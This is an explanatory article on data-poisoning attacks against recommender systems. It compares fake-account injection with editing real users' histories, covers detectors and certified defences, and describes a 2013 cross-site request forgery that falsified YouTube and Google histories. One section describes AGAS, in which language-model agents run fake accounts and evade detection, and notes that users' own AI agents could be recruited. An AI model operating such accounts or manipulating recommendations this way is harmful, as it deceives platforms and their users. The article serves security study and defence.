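# Poisoning recommender systems by changing real users' interactions

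## Recommender systems, implicit feedback and two ways to poison them

A recommender system picks a short list of items, such as films, songs, products or news stories, for each user of a service whose catalogue is too large to browse. Most such systems learn from users' behaviour. The service logs what each user clicked, played or bought, fits a statistical model to the log, and uses the model to guess what each user would choose next. Someone who gets false records into the log can change what the model learns, and so change the lists shown to users whose own records are untouched. This is a form of data poisoning, which means changing the data a model trains on so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

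An attacker, such as a seller or a record label, usually wants to promote one item, the target item, so that it appears in more people's lists. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) treats demotion as a special case of promotion, since promoting enough other items pushes a rival off the list. Most research assumes that the attacker registers fake accounts. A smaller body of work studies attackers who change the histories of existing accounts.

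### From a log to a list

Researchers usually write the log as a matrix $\mathbf{R}$ with one row for each of $M$ users and one column for each of $N$ items. An interaction is a recorded event that links a user to an item, such as a play or a purchase, and it fills one cell. Most cells stay empty. MovieLens 100K, a set of film ratings that Fang and colleagues used, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, so about 94% of its cells are empty. In their other dataset, of videos on Amazon, 99.9% are empty.

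The meaning of a filled cell depends on how the service collected it. Star ratings are explicit feedback, in which the user states an opinion, good or bad. Clicks, plays and purchases are implicit feedback, from which the service has to infer the opinion. Hu, Koren and Volinsky describe the limits of implicit feedback in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, which builds a recommender for television shows. Implicit data don't record dislikes, since someone who never watched a show may hate it or may never have heard of it. Even the positive records are noisy, because the viewer may have been asleep while the show was on. A higher count indicates more certainty rather than more enthusiasm, since people watch a series they quite like every week but a film they love only once. Hu and colleagues therefore split each count $r_{ui}$ (how often user $u$ watched show $i$) into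 a preference, which is 1 if the user watched at all and 0 otherwise, and a confidence $c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$. Setting $\alpha$ to 40 worked well for them. Many later papers keep only the 1s and 0s.

Collaborative filtering is the family of methods that predicts from this matrix alone, with no information about the items themselves. The assumption is that people who agreed before will agree again. One common version, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and takes the inner product of the two lists as the predicted score $\hat{y}_{ui}$. Training means finding numbers that fit $\mathbf{R}$. For 0/1 data a popular training rule is BPR (Bayesian personalised ranking), which Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, take as their standard objective. For each user it pairs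 an item $i$ that the user chose with an item $j$ that the user did not choose, and charges a penalty of

$$-\log \sigma(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is small when the chosen item scores well above the other one. Apart from a term that keeps the numbers from growing too large, the whole objective is a pile of such comparisons.

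After training, the system scores every item that a user does not already have and shows the user the $K$ highest-scoring items, called the top-$K$ list. $K$ is often 10. Papers on poisoning mostly measure success by the hit ratio, HR@$K$, which is the share of real users whose top-$K$ list contains the target item.

Operators retrain their models repeatedly because tastes and catalogues change. *How to Retrain Recommender System?* (2020) describes retraining daily, weekly or after a certain number of new interactions. It reports that the most common practice in industry at the time was to retrain on all the data, starting from the previous parameters. For a model like matrix factorisation, a false record in one user's row affects other users only after the model is retrained.

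### Two threat models

In fake-user injection, which the older literature calls shilling, the attacker registers new accounts and invents interactions for them. The real rows stay as they were and new rows appear underneath. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, give the definition, here in slightly different letters:

$$\mathbf{R}' = \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{R} \\ \mathbf{F} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{F} \in \{0,1\}^{m \times N}, \qquad m \le \delta M, \qquad \lVert \mathbf{F}_w \rVert_0 \le n.$$

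The number of fake accounts, $m$, is at most a fraction $\delta$ of the number of real users, and each fake account $w$ holds at most $n$ items. The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts non-zero entries.

In interaction modification there are no new accounts. The matrix keeps its size, and the attacker may change a limited number of its cells. Wang, Liu and Shen (2022), in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, write this as

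$$\mathbf{R}' \in \{0,1\}^{M \times N}, \qquad \lVert \mathbf{R}' - \mathbf{R} \rVert_0 \le \Delta.$$

$\Delta$ is the edit budget. Changing a 0 to a 1 invents an interaction, and changing a 1 to a 0 deletes one. The touched users are those whose rows change. The number of touched users is separate from $\Delta$, since a hundred edits could all be in one user's history or spread across a hundred users' histories.

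Under both models the attacker never sets the recommender's parameters directly. The attacker chooses data, the operator trains on the data, and only then does the attacker learn whether the choice was any good. This makes poisoning a two-level optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\mathbf{R}'} \ \mathrm{HR@}K(t;\, \theta^*) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \ \mathcal{L}_{rec}(\theta;\, \mathbf{R}').$$

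Here $t$ is the target item, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ is the training loss, such as the sum of BPR penalties. The left side is the attacker's problem and the right side is the operator's. Solving this exactly is hard because evaluating each candidate set of changes properly means training a whole model, and there are too many candidates to try. Choosing just two cells to flip in MovieLens 100K already allows more than a trillion combinations. Published attacks therefore approximate the solution. A common method is to treat the cells as if they could hold fractions, compute which of them would raise the target's score fastest, and round the result to 0s and 1s.

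Wang and colleagues leave the right side out of their formula and keep $\theta$ fixed. Their attack can still have an effect because their victim model, LightGCN, builds each user's representation from the items linked to that user in the interaction graph, so a new link changes the representation even with fixed parameters. Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) write out both levels for edits to real histories in *Potent but Stealthy*. Their victim is a sequential recommender, which predicts a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. The attacker replaces a few entries in each of a subset of training sequences, looking for the replacements that most increase the target's exposure after the recommender trains on the altered and untouched sequences together.

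### Five users and four items

A recommender simple enough to work by hand already shows how the two threat models differ. It counts how often items occur together in users' histories. Fang and colleagues describe its industrial relatives, association-rule recommenders, and name YouTube as a service that used them. The starting matrix is this:

| User | A | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
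| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system trains by counting how many users have each pair of items. User 5 has only A. Among the other users who have A, two also have B, one has C and none has T, so the system suggests B. The attacker wants it to suggest T instead, with T clearly ahead rather than tied, and does not change user 5's own history.

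Each fake account holding {A, T} adds one to T's count. Two such accounts bring T level with B at two, and a third puts T ahead. An attacker using fake accounts cannot lower B's count, because it comes from other people's rows.

With edits, the attacker replaces B with T in user 1's history, after which B, C and T each have a count of one. The same replacement in user 2's history gives T two, C one and B none, so two replacements are enough to put T first. The table compares this with a third case, in which the attacker can only add interactions to real users' histories.

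| Change | New accounts | Touched users | Cells filled or emptied | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three fake accounts with {A, T} | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| T added for users 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B replaced by T for users 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Access to real histories therefore reduces the number an attacker needs only if they can delete interactions. An attacker who can only add to histories still needs three for T to outnumber B, just as the other attacker needed three accounts. Each replacement closes the gap between T and B by two, because it adds one T and removes one B. If B had occurred with A a hundred times instead of twice, the attacker who can only add would need 101 histories or accounts, and the one who can replace would need 51.

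The comparison depends on what one counts, though. A replacement empties one cell and fills another, so the two replacements use four units of $\Delta$, while the three additions use three. Changing one cell can move the gap by at most one, so under a strict limit on changed cells, deletion gains the attacker nothing in this example. Deletion does reduce the number of people whose histories the attacker has to reach. Papers differ on the unit. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) limits edits by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ, so one replacement is one edit. The attack in the last row counts as two edits by that measure and four by the measure of Wang and colleagues.

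BPR comparisons behave similarly, although trained models do not count pairs. In the original matrix, users 1 and 2 each contribute a comparison that favours B over T. Three fake accounts add three comparisons that favour T over B, but leave the two original comparisons in the training set. Adding T to user 1's history removes that user's comparison, since user 1 now has both items. Replacing B with T reverses it. How much these changes affect user 5's list depends on the model and the rest of the data, so the ratio of two to three will not necessarily hold elsewhere.

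Unlike fake accounts, edits can also reduce the number of real users who might be recommended T. Users 1 and 2 now have T in their histories, so a system that leaves out items already in a user's history will not recommend it to them.

### Why 0/1 data removes extreme ratings

With star ratings, an attacker chooses a value as well as an item. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, describe the conventional method, which gives the highest rating to an item the attacker wants to promote and the lowest to one the attacker wants to demote. In the attack that Fang and colleagues designed, every fake account gives the target the maximum score and then rates some other items. It draws those scores from a distribution fitted to each item's real ratings, so that the account resembles ordinary users.

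In 0/1 data, an attacker can't choose a rating value, only which cells to change. A forged 1 for T has the same value as a genuine 1, and the format has no entry for "dislikes B". An attacker who can only add 1s therefore has to work against B indirectly, by promoting T or other items. An attacker who can delete 1s can remove B's, which is about as close to a bad review as the format allows.

Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 40, which gives a single recorded event a confidence of 41 and an empty cell a confidence of 1. Deleting one record of B therefore removes strong evidence for B and leaves very weak evidence against it. The argument stops applying if the system keeps counts instead of reducing them to 0 and 1. Ten forged plays of a song then raise the confidence of that cell to 401, so repetition partly substitutes for the five-star rating.

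### What the attacker can read, know and change

The edit budget limits how much the attacker changes, but attacks with equal budgets can differ greatly in what the attacker must first be able to see and reach.

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, assume an attacker who can read the whole matrix, on the grounds that ratings on sites such as Amazon and Yelp are public and can be collected with a crawler. They also tested a weaker attacker who had 30% of the ratings. On MovieLens-1M, a larger set of film ratings, with fake users equal to 5% of real ones, a randomly chosen target reached a hit ratio of 0.0092 with this weaker attacker, nearly as high as the 0.0099 it reached when the attacker had all the ratings.

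Implicit feedback is harder to obtain, and the literature disagrees about how much harder. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, call access to the full training data a restrictive or even unrealistic assumption, since clicks and views are very difficult for an outsider to obtain. Xie and colleagues assume that access, and point to open programming interfaces and public user profiles. Both are probably right about some services, since a music service with public playlists exposes a good deal of data while a shop's click log exposes none. Interaction modification also requires more specific knowledge of the data than injection does. An attacker who registers accounts with {A, T} only has to guess that A is a good companion for T, but one who replaces B with T has to know whose histories contain B. *AlignPoison* (2026)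 describes an attacker who can inject synthetic histories, view the catalogue and query the recommender for top-$K$ lists, but cannot see any real user's sequence. This attacker could try injecting {A, T} but could not tell which users' histories contain B.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning as white-box if the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries return, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. Papers on recommenders apply these labels loosely, so you can't tell from the label alone whether the attacker has the data. The black-box attacker in Fang and colleagues' experiments does not know the algorithm but still has the rating matrix, and Xie and colleagues call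 nearly the same position gray-box.

An attacker without access to the model plans the changes on a surrogate, a stand-in model trained by the attacker. In the 2021 paper, Yue and colleagues built one without any real training data. They fed the victim model's recommendations back to it as if a user had followed them, which produced plausible histories, and then trained a copy to reproduce the ranked lists it returned. Changes planned on a surrogate are somewhat less effective on the real system. Xie and colleagues ran an older fake-account attack on MovieLens-1M, which raised the targets' HR@10 by 32% on the type of model used for planning and by 16% to 22% on three other types.

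The two threat models differ most in the write access they require. Injection requires an open registration page and accounts that survive the platform's filters. Modification requires access to other people's histories or their cooperation, and the proposed methods include malware, forged web requests and offering customers a voucher. Su and colleagues argue that attacks with fake users are impractical because they need large-scale account access or many fake profiles. This argument is weaker than it looks, because editing real histories requires access to an account for every user whose history is changed, and *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports noticeable effects from fake accounts amounting to 0.05% of a platform's user base.

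The route also determines which edits are possible. An attacker who offers vouchers can add purchases but not delete them. The attack on individual profiles in Yue and colleagues' 2021 paper appends items to the end of a history, while the attack in their 2022 paper can replace an item anywhere in the sequence if the new item is similar enough to the old one. Wang and colleagues define a budget that covers both additions and deletions, but the algorithm they describe only fills empty cells, which fits their assumption that the attacker persuades a few users to rate the target highly.

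Interactions that an attacker adds to a user's history may affect recommendations soon afterward. *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice* (2022) distinguishes updates to the data a model uses for inference from updates to its training data, and an edited history can enter through either. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a deployed system with both kinds of update. User histories can refresh while the model's weights stay fixed, and the operators fine-tune the weights daily, with one to two days between the latest training events and the predictions that depend on them. *TAGR* (2026), an advertising recommender for live streams at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trains continually on small batches from the incoming log and periodically copies the new parameters to its servers.

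The two-level formula assumes that the operator trains on $\mathbf{R}'$ as though $\mathbf{R}$ had never existed. A system that learns only from new events has already trained on the interaction that the attacker deletes today, and no later update reverses that training. *X-split Argus* takes its daily prediction targets from the most recent three days, so removing a purchase from last year would change the model's input history but not its targets. The advantage of replacement over addition in the worked example therefore depends on full retraining from the edited log.

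### "Data poisoning" and "profile pollution"

The term "data poisoning" can mislead because much of the literature on recommenders uses it more narrowly than NIST does. NIST defines it as control over part of the training data by "inserting or modifying training samples", which covers both fake accounts and edited histories. Huang and colleagues treat data poisoning and shilling as synonyms, and *PORE* (2023), a paper on provable defences, defines a data poisoning attack as one that creates fake users. These papers and others use a separate term, profile pollution, for tampering with a real user's history. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) makes the same distinction between forged users and altered behaviour data.

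That division conflates whose record the attacker changes with whether the model trains on the change. Fang and colleagues put poisoning at "training time" and profile pollution at "testing time", when a finished model makes its recommendations, which was accurate for the attacks they had in mind. For example, the profile pollution attack in the 2021 paper by Yue and colleagues takes one user's sequence $x$, appends items $z$, and looks for the $z$ that most raises the target's exposure in the output for $[x; z]$, without retraining the model. In the worked example, this would mean appending C to user 5's history, which then holds A and C. If the system adds up the existing counts for both items, B scores two and T's score rises from zero to one. T moves from third place to second in that user's list, behind B, and no other user's list changes.

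The replacements for users 1 and 2 are a different kind of attack. They count as profile pollution by the first question because they alter real histories, but they work through training and affect a user whom the attacker never touched. Su and colleagues use this kind of attack, which they call profile pollution, and their formula includes retraining. Wang and colleagues call their edits a targeted topological attack, after the graph of users and items. "Interaction modification" is a plainer term for changes to existing users' records that poison training.

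The choice of term affects which objections apply. Huang and colleagues say that profile pollution cannot work against item-to-item recommenders, which suggest items that go with a given item, because an item has no profile to pollute. This is true if the model is already trained, but not if the system then trains on the altered histories, because the co-occurrence counts between items come from those histories. In the example above, two edits were enough to change the counts. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, a survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), also leaves a gap by formalising poisoning as a set of malicious users, controlled by the attacker, whose data join the original dataset. Read literally, this definition covers only adding data and does not cover an attack that deletes a real user's interaction.

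## Fake-account attacks and the defences built against them

An attacker who registers fake accounts must choose what to put in them besides the target item. The simplest attacks fill them with random or popular items. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) instead chose the contents by optimisation. They assume the attacker knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings, and justify this as a worst case for the operator to plan for. The attacker may add a fixed number of accounts with a fixed number of ratings each.

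To avoid retraining the model for every candidate rating, Li and colleagues use the fact that training stops where the slope of the loss is zero. At that point an item's list of numbers, $\mathbf{y}_i$, depends in a known way on its raters' lists, $\mathbf{x}_k$, and on the ratings they gave. If those users' lists stay fixed, changing one rating $r_{ui}$ moves the item by

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}_i}{\partial r_{ui}} = \Big(\lambda \mathbf{I} + \sum_{k} \mathbf{x}_k \mathbf{x}_k^\top\Big)^{-1} \mathbf{x}_u,$$

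where the sum runs over everyone who rated item $i$, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the numbers small. The sum grows with each rater, so one fake rating generally moves an obscure item further than a popular one. Nothing in the formula requires user $u$ to be fake. An attacker with access to real accounts could use the same calculation to decide whose ratings to change.

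In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) designed their attack to change top-$K$ lists instead of predicted ratings. They built the fake accounts one at a time and concentrated on a subset of influential real users, whom they found by estimating how much the target item's predicted scores would change if a given rating were removed from the training data. On data from the review site Yelp, fake accounts equal to 0.5% of real ones put a random target item into the lists of 150 times more users. The ratio is that large partly because a random item appears in few lists before the attack. An attacker who can delete interactions would also want to estimate the effect of removing a rating, though Fang and colleagues used the estimate only to choose which users to focus on.

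### Promoting a second item first

IndirectAD, an attack by Mao and colleagues, relies on a companion item, like the fake accounts holding {A, T} in the worked example. But it looks for a companion that is easy to get recommended, called the trigger item. Pushing the target directly takes many accounts if it is far from what users like, so IndirectAD pushes the trigger and puts both items in the same fake accounts. In a factorisation model, two items that share many users tend to end up with similar numbers, so a user who gets a high score for the trigger tends to get a higher score for the target too.

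The attacker first trains a surrogate on part of the data. For each candidate trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimisation to promote that item and records how far the attack's loss falls, and the item with the largest fall becomes the trigger. Testing all 20,679 items in a dataset of Amazon books took about 3.4 hours. Testing only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the final hit ratio. The attacker then fills the fake accounts with random items, adds the trigger and the target to each, and adjusts the contents step by step to reduce

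$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{target} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{trigger},$$

restoring the pair after every step. Each $\mathcal{L}$ is small when its item ranks well. The main experiments use $w = 0.5$, but the choice hardly matters: with $w$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, HR@20 stayed between 0.95% and 1.04% in one test on the books data. This suggests that the pairing does much of the work.

Mao and colleagues used WRMF, the weighted factorisation that Hu and colleagues introduced for implicit feedback, to plan every attack. They tested each attack on WRMF and on two neural recommenders, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. The table gives HR@20, as a percentage of targeted users, before and after an attack with fake accounts equal in number to 0.05% of users.

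| Dataset | Real users | Fake accounts | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 5 | 0 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.10 | 0 → 0.48 |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 19,008 | 4 | 0.013 → 0.029 | 0.017 → 0.021 | 0.076 → 0.168 |
| Steam (video games) | 31,971 | 7 | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.24 | 0 → 0.12 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 1 | 5.82 → 6.20 | 5.57 → 5.99 | 7.04 → 7.25 |

The number of accounts is small, and it is an even smaller share of all users than 0.05%, because Mao and colleagues calculate that percentage from only the half of the users that the attacker can see. In the books data, five accounts are about 0.02% of all users.

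The effects are small too. All the figures for books are multiples of 1/1,050, so 0.38% probably means four hits in 1,050 chances. On MovieLens-1M, the single fake account added 0.21 percentage points for Mult-VAE, which is well within the noise, since two runs of the same model without any attack differed by 0.63 points.

The books figures in the table also come from an easier task, in which the attacker targets a cluster of users with similar tastes. When the attacker targeted a random third of users instead, HR@20 on WRMF was 0.01%. In a later test with random users and fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users, IndirectAD reached 0.19% (standard deviation 0.05) and an older injection attack reached 0.15% (standard deviation 0.03), so IndirectAD's advantage was slight. With fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users, its advantage was clear, at 0.74% against 0.31%. IndirectAD can therefore get an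 obscure item into a few lists with very few accounts, but these results don't show that 0.05% is enough for wide exposure.

Mao and colleagues compare their result with earlier attacks, which they say typically needed at least 1% of users. That figure is better understood as a convention than as a measured minimum. Xie and colleagues also set their fake accounts at 1%, but Fang and colleagues had already reported a large relative effect with 0.5% in 2020.

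### Accounts run by language models

In September 2026 Nguyen and colleagues described AGAS, an attack in which language-model agents operate the fake accounts. In each of up to 18 rounds, a coordinating agent gives every account one of four roles: testing which actions the platform accepts, behaving like an ordinary user, promoting the target, or doing nothing. The coordinator tracks the target's rank in the recommendation lists that some of its accounts receive, and it slows down if the platform seems to be discarding their actions.

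On MovieLens-100K, with matrix factorisation trained by BPR, an unpopular target reached 4.0% of test users' top-10 lists, compared with 0.18% without an attack and 1.36% with the best earlier attack. Getting a target into the top 10 took about 24 minutes and needed no training. Nguyen and colleagues tried budgets from 0.5% to 3% of users but do not state which one produced these figures, so the figures can't be compared directly with IndirectAD's.

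AGAS was also harder to detect. On MovieLens-100K, one conventional detector found 89% of the fake accounts from an earlier agent-based attack and 35% of those from AGAS. The detector's reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if between a third and a half of the tested accounts were fake. Finding the fake accounts among a hundred times as many real ones would be harder.

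Part of the motivation for AGAS is that websites increasingly let AI agents rate and buy things for their users. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an attacker could recruit these agents. If the agents acted through their owners' accounts, this would be interaction modification, but the experiments cover only new accounts.

### How many writes each attack needs

An attack that edits real users' histories can add far fewer interactions than one that uses fake accounts. Gowalla is a log of places that people visited, and the version common in research on graph-based recommenders has 29,858 users and 1,027,370 interactions, or 34.4 per user. Xie and colleagues follow a convention in which fake accounts equal 1% of real ones and each holds as many items as the average user. On Gowalla, this means 299 accounts and about 10,300 interactions. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker persuades a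 few real users to choose the target, which adds between 7 and 25 interactions.

Most of the 10,300 interactions are filler. If each fake account chooses the target once, only 299 interactions involve it, and the rest make the accounts look normal or link the target to other items. A real account already has a history, so an attacker who edits it doesn't need to add filler. The gap also depends on which injection attack is used for the comparison. One that adds fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users would add 15 accounts to Gowalla, with a little over 500 interactions in total.

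These figures count writes without accounting for what each one costs. Once an attacker has an account, a script can produce its 34 interactions at almost no cost, so most of the expense is in registering the account and keeping it active. The cost of an edit comes from gaining access to someone else's history. If the cost of producing interactions is ignored, 25 edits are cheaper than 299 accounts when one edit costs less than 12 times as much as one account, and cheaper than 15 accounts when it costs less than 0.6 times as much. Both comparisons assume that the attacks work equally well, which nobody has established.

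### Looking for abnormal accounts

An operator can't rely on overall accuracy to notice a poisoning attack. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran six injection attacks on three datasets. On average, the poisoned recommender kept at least 95.9% of its normal hit ratio for items that users really chose. Detectors therefore examine accounts one by one to find unusual ones.

SemanticShield detects fake accounts in two stages. The first uses only behaviour. It flags an account if too many of its items are unpopular or if its history is too similar to any other account's, since fake accounts from one attack often share items. Accounts that pass both filters are treated as genuine. In the second stage, a small language model reads the titles and descriptions of a flagged account's items and labels the account real or fake. Li and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning,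 with a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for labelling a real one fake.

Tests of SemanticShield used film ratings, news clicks and clothing purchases. The fake accounts numbered 1% of the real ones and had interaction histories of average length. SemanticShield detected between 99.4% and 100% of the fake accounts, averaged over the six attacks, and wrongly flagged between 0.07% and 0.51% of real users. It also detected at least 96.7% of the fake accounts from two attacks absent from its training data.

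These results are very good, but how useful they are depends on the number of fake accounts. At the highest of those false-alarm rates, the detector flags 51 of every 10,000 real users. If there are also 100 fake accounts, about a third of the flagged accounts belong to real users. If there are five, as in an attack at 0.05% of users, about nine in ten do, even if the detector catches all five.

Li and colleagues did not test real accounts with altered histories, but a rough calculation shows that little of the signal would remain. Suppose two real users have 34 items each and share five. The cosine similarity between their 0/1 histories, the usual measure, is 5/34, or 0.15. If the attacker adds T to both, it rises to 6/35, or 0.17. If four of a user's items were unpopular and T is unpopular too, the unpopular share rises from 12% to 14%. SemanticShield compresses the histories before comparing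 them, so its similarity scores would differ, but one extra item will rarely push an ordinary user past either threshold. Most of the altered accounts would therefore never reach the language model. Any that did would contain a single odd item among 35, and many genuine histories also contain a gift or a stray click.

Pairs of items give a slightly stronger signal. Mao and colleagues built a detector that scores an account by how often its items occur together in the whole dataset. With 0.1% fake accounts, it ranked an IndirectAD account above a real one 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But adding T to a history of 34 items brings the total to 595 pairs, of which only 34 are new, so about 94% of the account's score would still come from genuine pairs.

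The calculation changes if the attacker makes many edits per user, because a history with half its interactions replaced resembles a fake account's, even if the account belongs to a real user. To avoid this kind of detector, an attacker would therefore need to spread the edits over many users, which requires access to more accounts.

When an attack changes real users' interactions, the target item can still show signs of it. An item with ten interactions that suddenly gains 25 stands out no matter who owns the accounts, and Mao and colleagues suggest monitoring abrupt changes in which items occur together, especially for unpopular targets. However, a favourable review can cause the same pattern, and the change would be hard to see if the target were popular. After an alarm, the operator can delete a fake account, but with a real customer it has to work out which of the 35 interactions is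 false.

### A guarantee from random subsets

Attackers can adapt to detection methods. *PORE* instead gives a guarantee that holds however the attacker fills in the fake accounts. It draws a random subset of $s$ users, trains a recommender on their rows alone, and repeats this many times (100,000 in the main experiments). Each model votes on what to recommend to the users in its own subset, and a user receives the $N$ items with the most votes. If there are few fake users, many subsets contain none of them, and the attacker cannot influence the votes of the models trained on those subsets.

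The guarantee is a number $r$ for each user. Suppose that $\mathcal{T}(\mathbf{R}', u)$ is the list that user $u$ receives after training on the poisoned matrix $\mathbf{R}'$, and that $I_u$ is the list the same user would have received without an attack. Then

$$\min_{\mathbf{R}'} \ \lvert I_u \cap \mathcal{T}(\mathbf{R}', u) \rvert \ \ge \ r,$$

where the minimum covers every possible attack with at most $e$ fake users. At least $r$ of the original items are sure to stay. The attacker may know everything about the system, and each fake user may rate every item in the catalogue. Voting costs little accuracy in ordinary use. On MovieLens-1M, an item-based recommender had 27.0% of its top-10 suggestions correct when trained normally and 26.3% with voting over subsets of 1,000 users.

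The certificate does not rule out item promotion. If it guarantees that seven of ten recommended items stay, the promoted item could still take one of the other three places. PORE's proof addresses attacks that aim to degrade recommendations in general and leaves a bound on targeted promotion to future work.

The guarantee also doesn't cover edits to real users' histories. The proof assumes that the attacker only adds fake users, so the guarantee no longer holds if even one cell in a real user's row is changed.

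The sampling idea does carry over, at least in part, because a subset without any altered user produces the same model as before the attack. The following figures are a calculation from that idea and not a result in *PORE*. With 6,040 users, subsets of 200 and 12 altered users, the share of subsets that contain none of the 12 is

$$\binom{6028}{200} \Big/ \binom{6040}{200} \approx 0.67.$$

The default subset for MovieLens-1M is 500 users, and only about 35% of subsets that size contain no altered users. With 25 altered users, the shares drop to 43% for subsets of 200 and 11% for subsets of 500. Only the number of altered users matters here, so 25 edits to one history weaken the guarantee less than one edit to each of 25 histories.

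Altered users can also shift the vote more than the same number of fake users. Suppose item A has more votes than item B for an untouched user. Fake users add models that may vote for B, but they leave every clean subset in place. Altered users spoil some of the subsets that used to vote for A. Those may now vote for B, so each spoiled model can close the gap by two votes, as each replacement did in the worked example. With subsets of 200 and each model voting for one item, A is safe from 12 fake users under PORE's simplest condition if its lead exceeds 49% of the original votes cast for that user. The corresponding worst-case figure for 12 altered users is 66%. With subsets of 500, both figures are above 100%, so neither simple condition can hold. PORE has a sharper bound for fake users, which considers several rival items together, and someone could probably derive a similar one for altered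 users.

Smaller subsets of users would strengthen the guarantee but reduce accuracy, since each model would learn from fewer people. They wouldn't help the users whose histories were altered. Only models whose subset includes a given user vote on that user's recommendations, so every model that votes on an altered user's list has trained on the altered history. Stability training, which tries to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its data, doesn't require splitting up the users.

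## Forged requests that altered real users' histories

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) found a way for an attacker to alter real users' histories on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search. The victim only had to open a web page that contained the attack, in most cases while logged in to the service. The attacker needed no passwords and no flaw in the victim's browser.

The method is called cross-site request forgery. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user, and the browser attaches it to every later request to that site. A web page can also make the browser request things from other sites, which is how a blog displays a video stored elsewhere. In 2013, browsers normally attached the other site's cookies to those requests too, so a request caused by the page carried the user's login. Without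 further checks, the other site could not distinguish it from a request the user had made. If the request reported that the user was watching a video, the site recorded a viewing that never happened.

### Watch histories on YouTube

To promote a target video on YouTube, Xing and colleagues added "seed" videos to victims' histories. Viewers of the seed videos often watched the target as well, and YouTube's personal recommendations came from videos that people with similar histories had enjoyed. Adding the target itself would have kept it out of a victim's recommendations, because YouTube left out anything the user had already watched.

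Each seed required two forged signals, one that the user had started the video and one that the user had watched it for a long time. Sending only the first signal made YouTube treat the video as watched but not enjoyed, so YouTube stopped recommending it and did not use it to find similar videos. An attacker who can only add entries to a victim's history can therefore remove a competitor from that victim's recommendations. In the worked example with five users, adding B to user 5's history would stop the system from suggesting B to that user.

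The first tests used new accounts. Xing and colleagues picked 100 popular channels, chose 25 target videos from each, and forged viewings of suitable seeds. They then used the altered accounts to open 114 ordinary videos. For every channel, target videos appeared beside all 114. YouTube showed 20 to 40 suggestions next to a video, two of them personalised, and target videos filled both of those places. This was an easy test because a new account has no other history to compete with the forged entries.

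Real accounts were harder to influence. Xing and colleagues recruited 22 volunteers with long watch histories and promoted a channel whose videos averaged about 2,000 views. Each volunteer then watched three videos of their own choice. For 14 of the 22 volunteers (64%), a target appeared in the suggestions all three times. The volunteers reported their suggestions only after the attack, so some might have seen the channel without it, though that is unlikely for such a small channel. Among the ten volunteers who also shared their histories, the attack tended to work less well on accounts with longer histories, but one with almost 3,500 viewings still showed a target nearly 80% of the time.

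It is unclear how long the effect lasted, because the volunteers watched their videos immediately after the attack. However, their histories showed that YouTube was still basing recommendations on videos watched two weeks earlier.

### Searches and product views

On Google Search, the attacker forged searches to move a chosen web page up the victim's results. One to three forged searches could affect the real searches that followed, for at most four searches or ten minutes. Of 846 web pages that were on the first page of results but not at the top, 371 (44%) rose by at least one place. Of 1,290 on the second or third page, 358 (28%) moved to the first page.

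A longer-lasting version used 25 forged searches. Xing and colleagues counted a success only if the web page kept its higher ranking after 20 unrelated searches. The attack succeeded for 17% of web pages that started on the first page of results and for under 1% of those that started lower. They tried up to 25 sets of search terms for each web page and kept the best, so a single attempt would succeed less often. However, an attacker could do the same testing on a private account before attacking anyone else.

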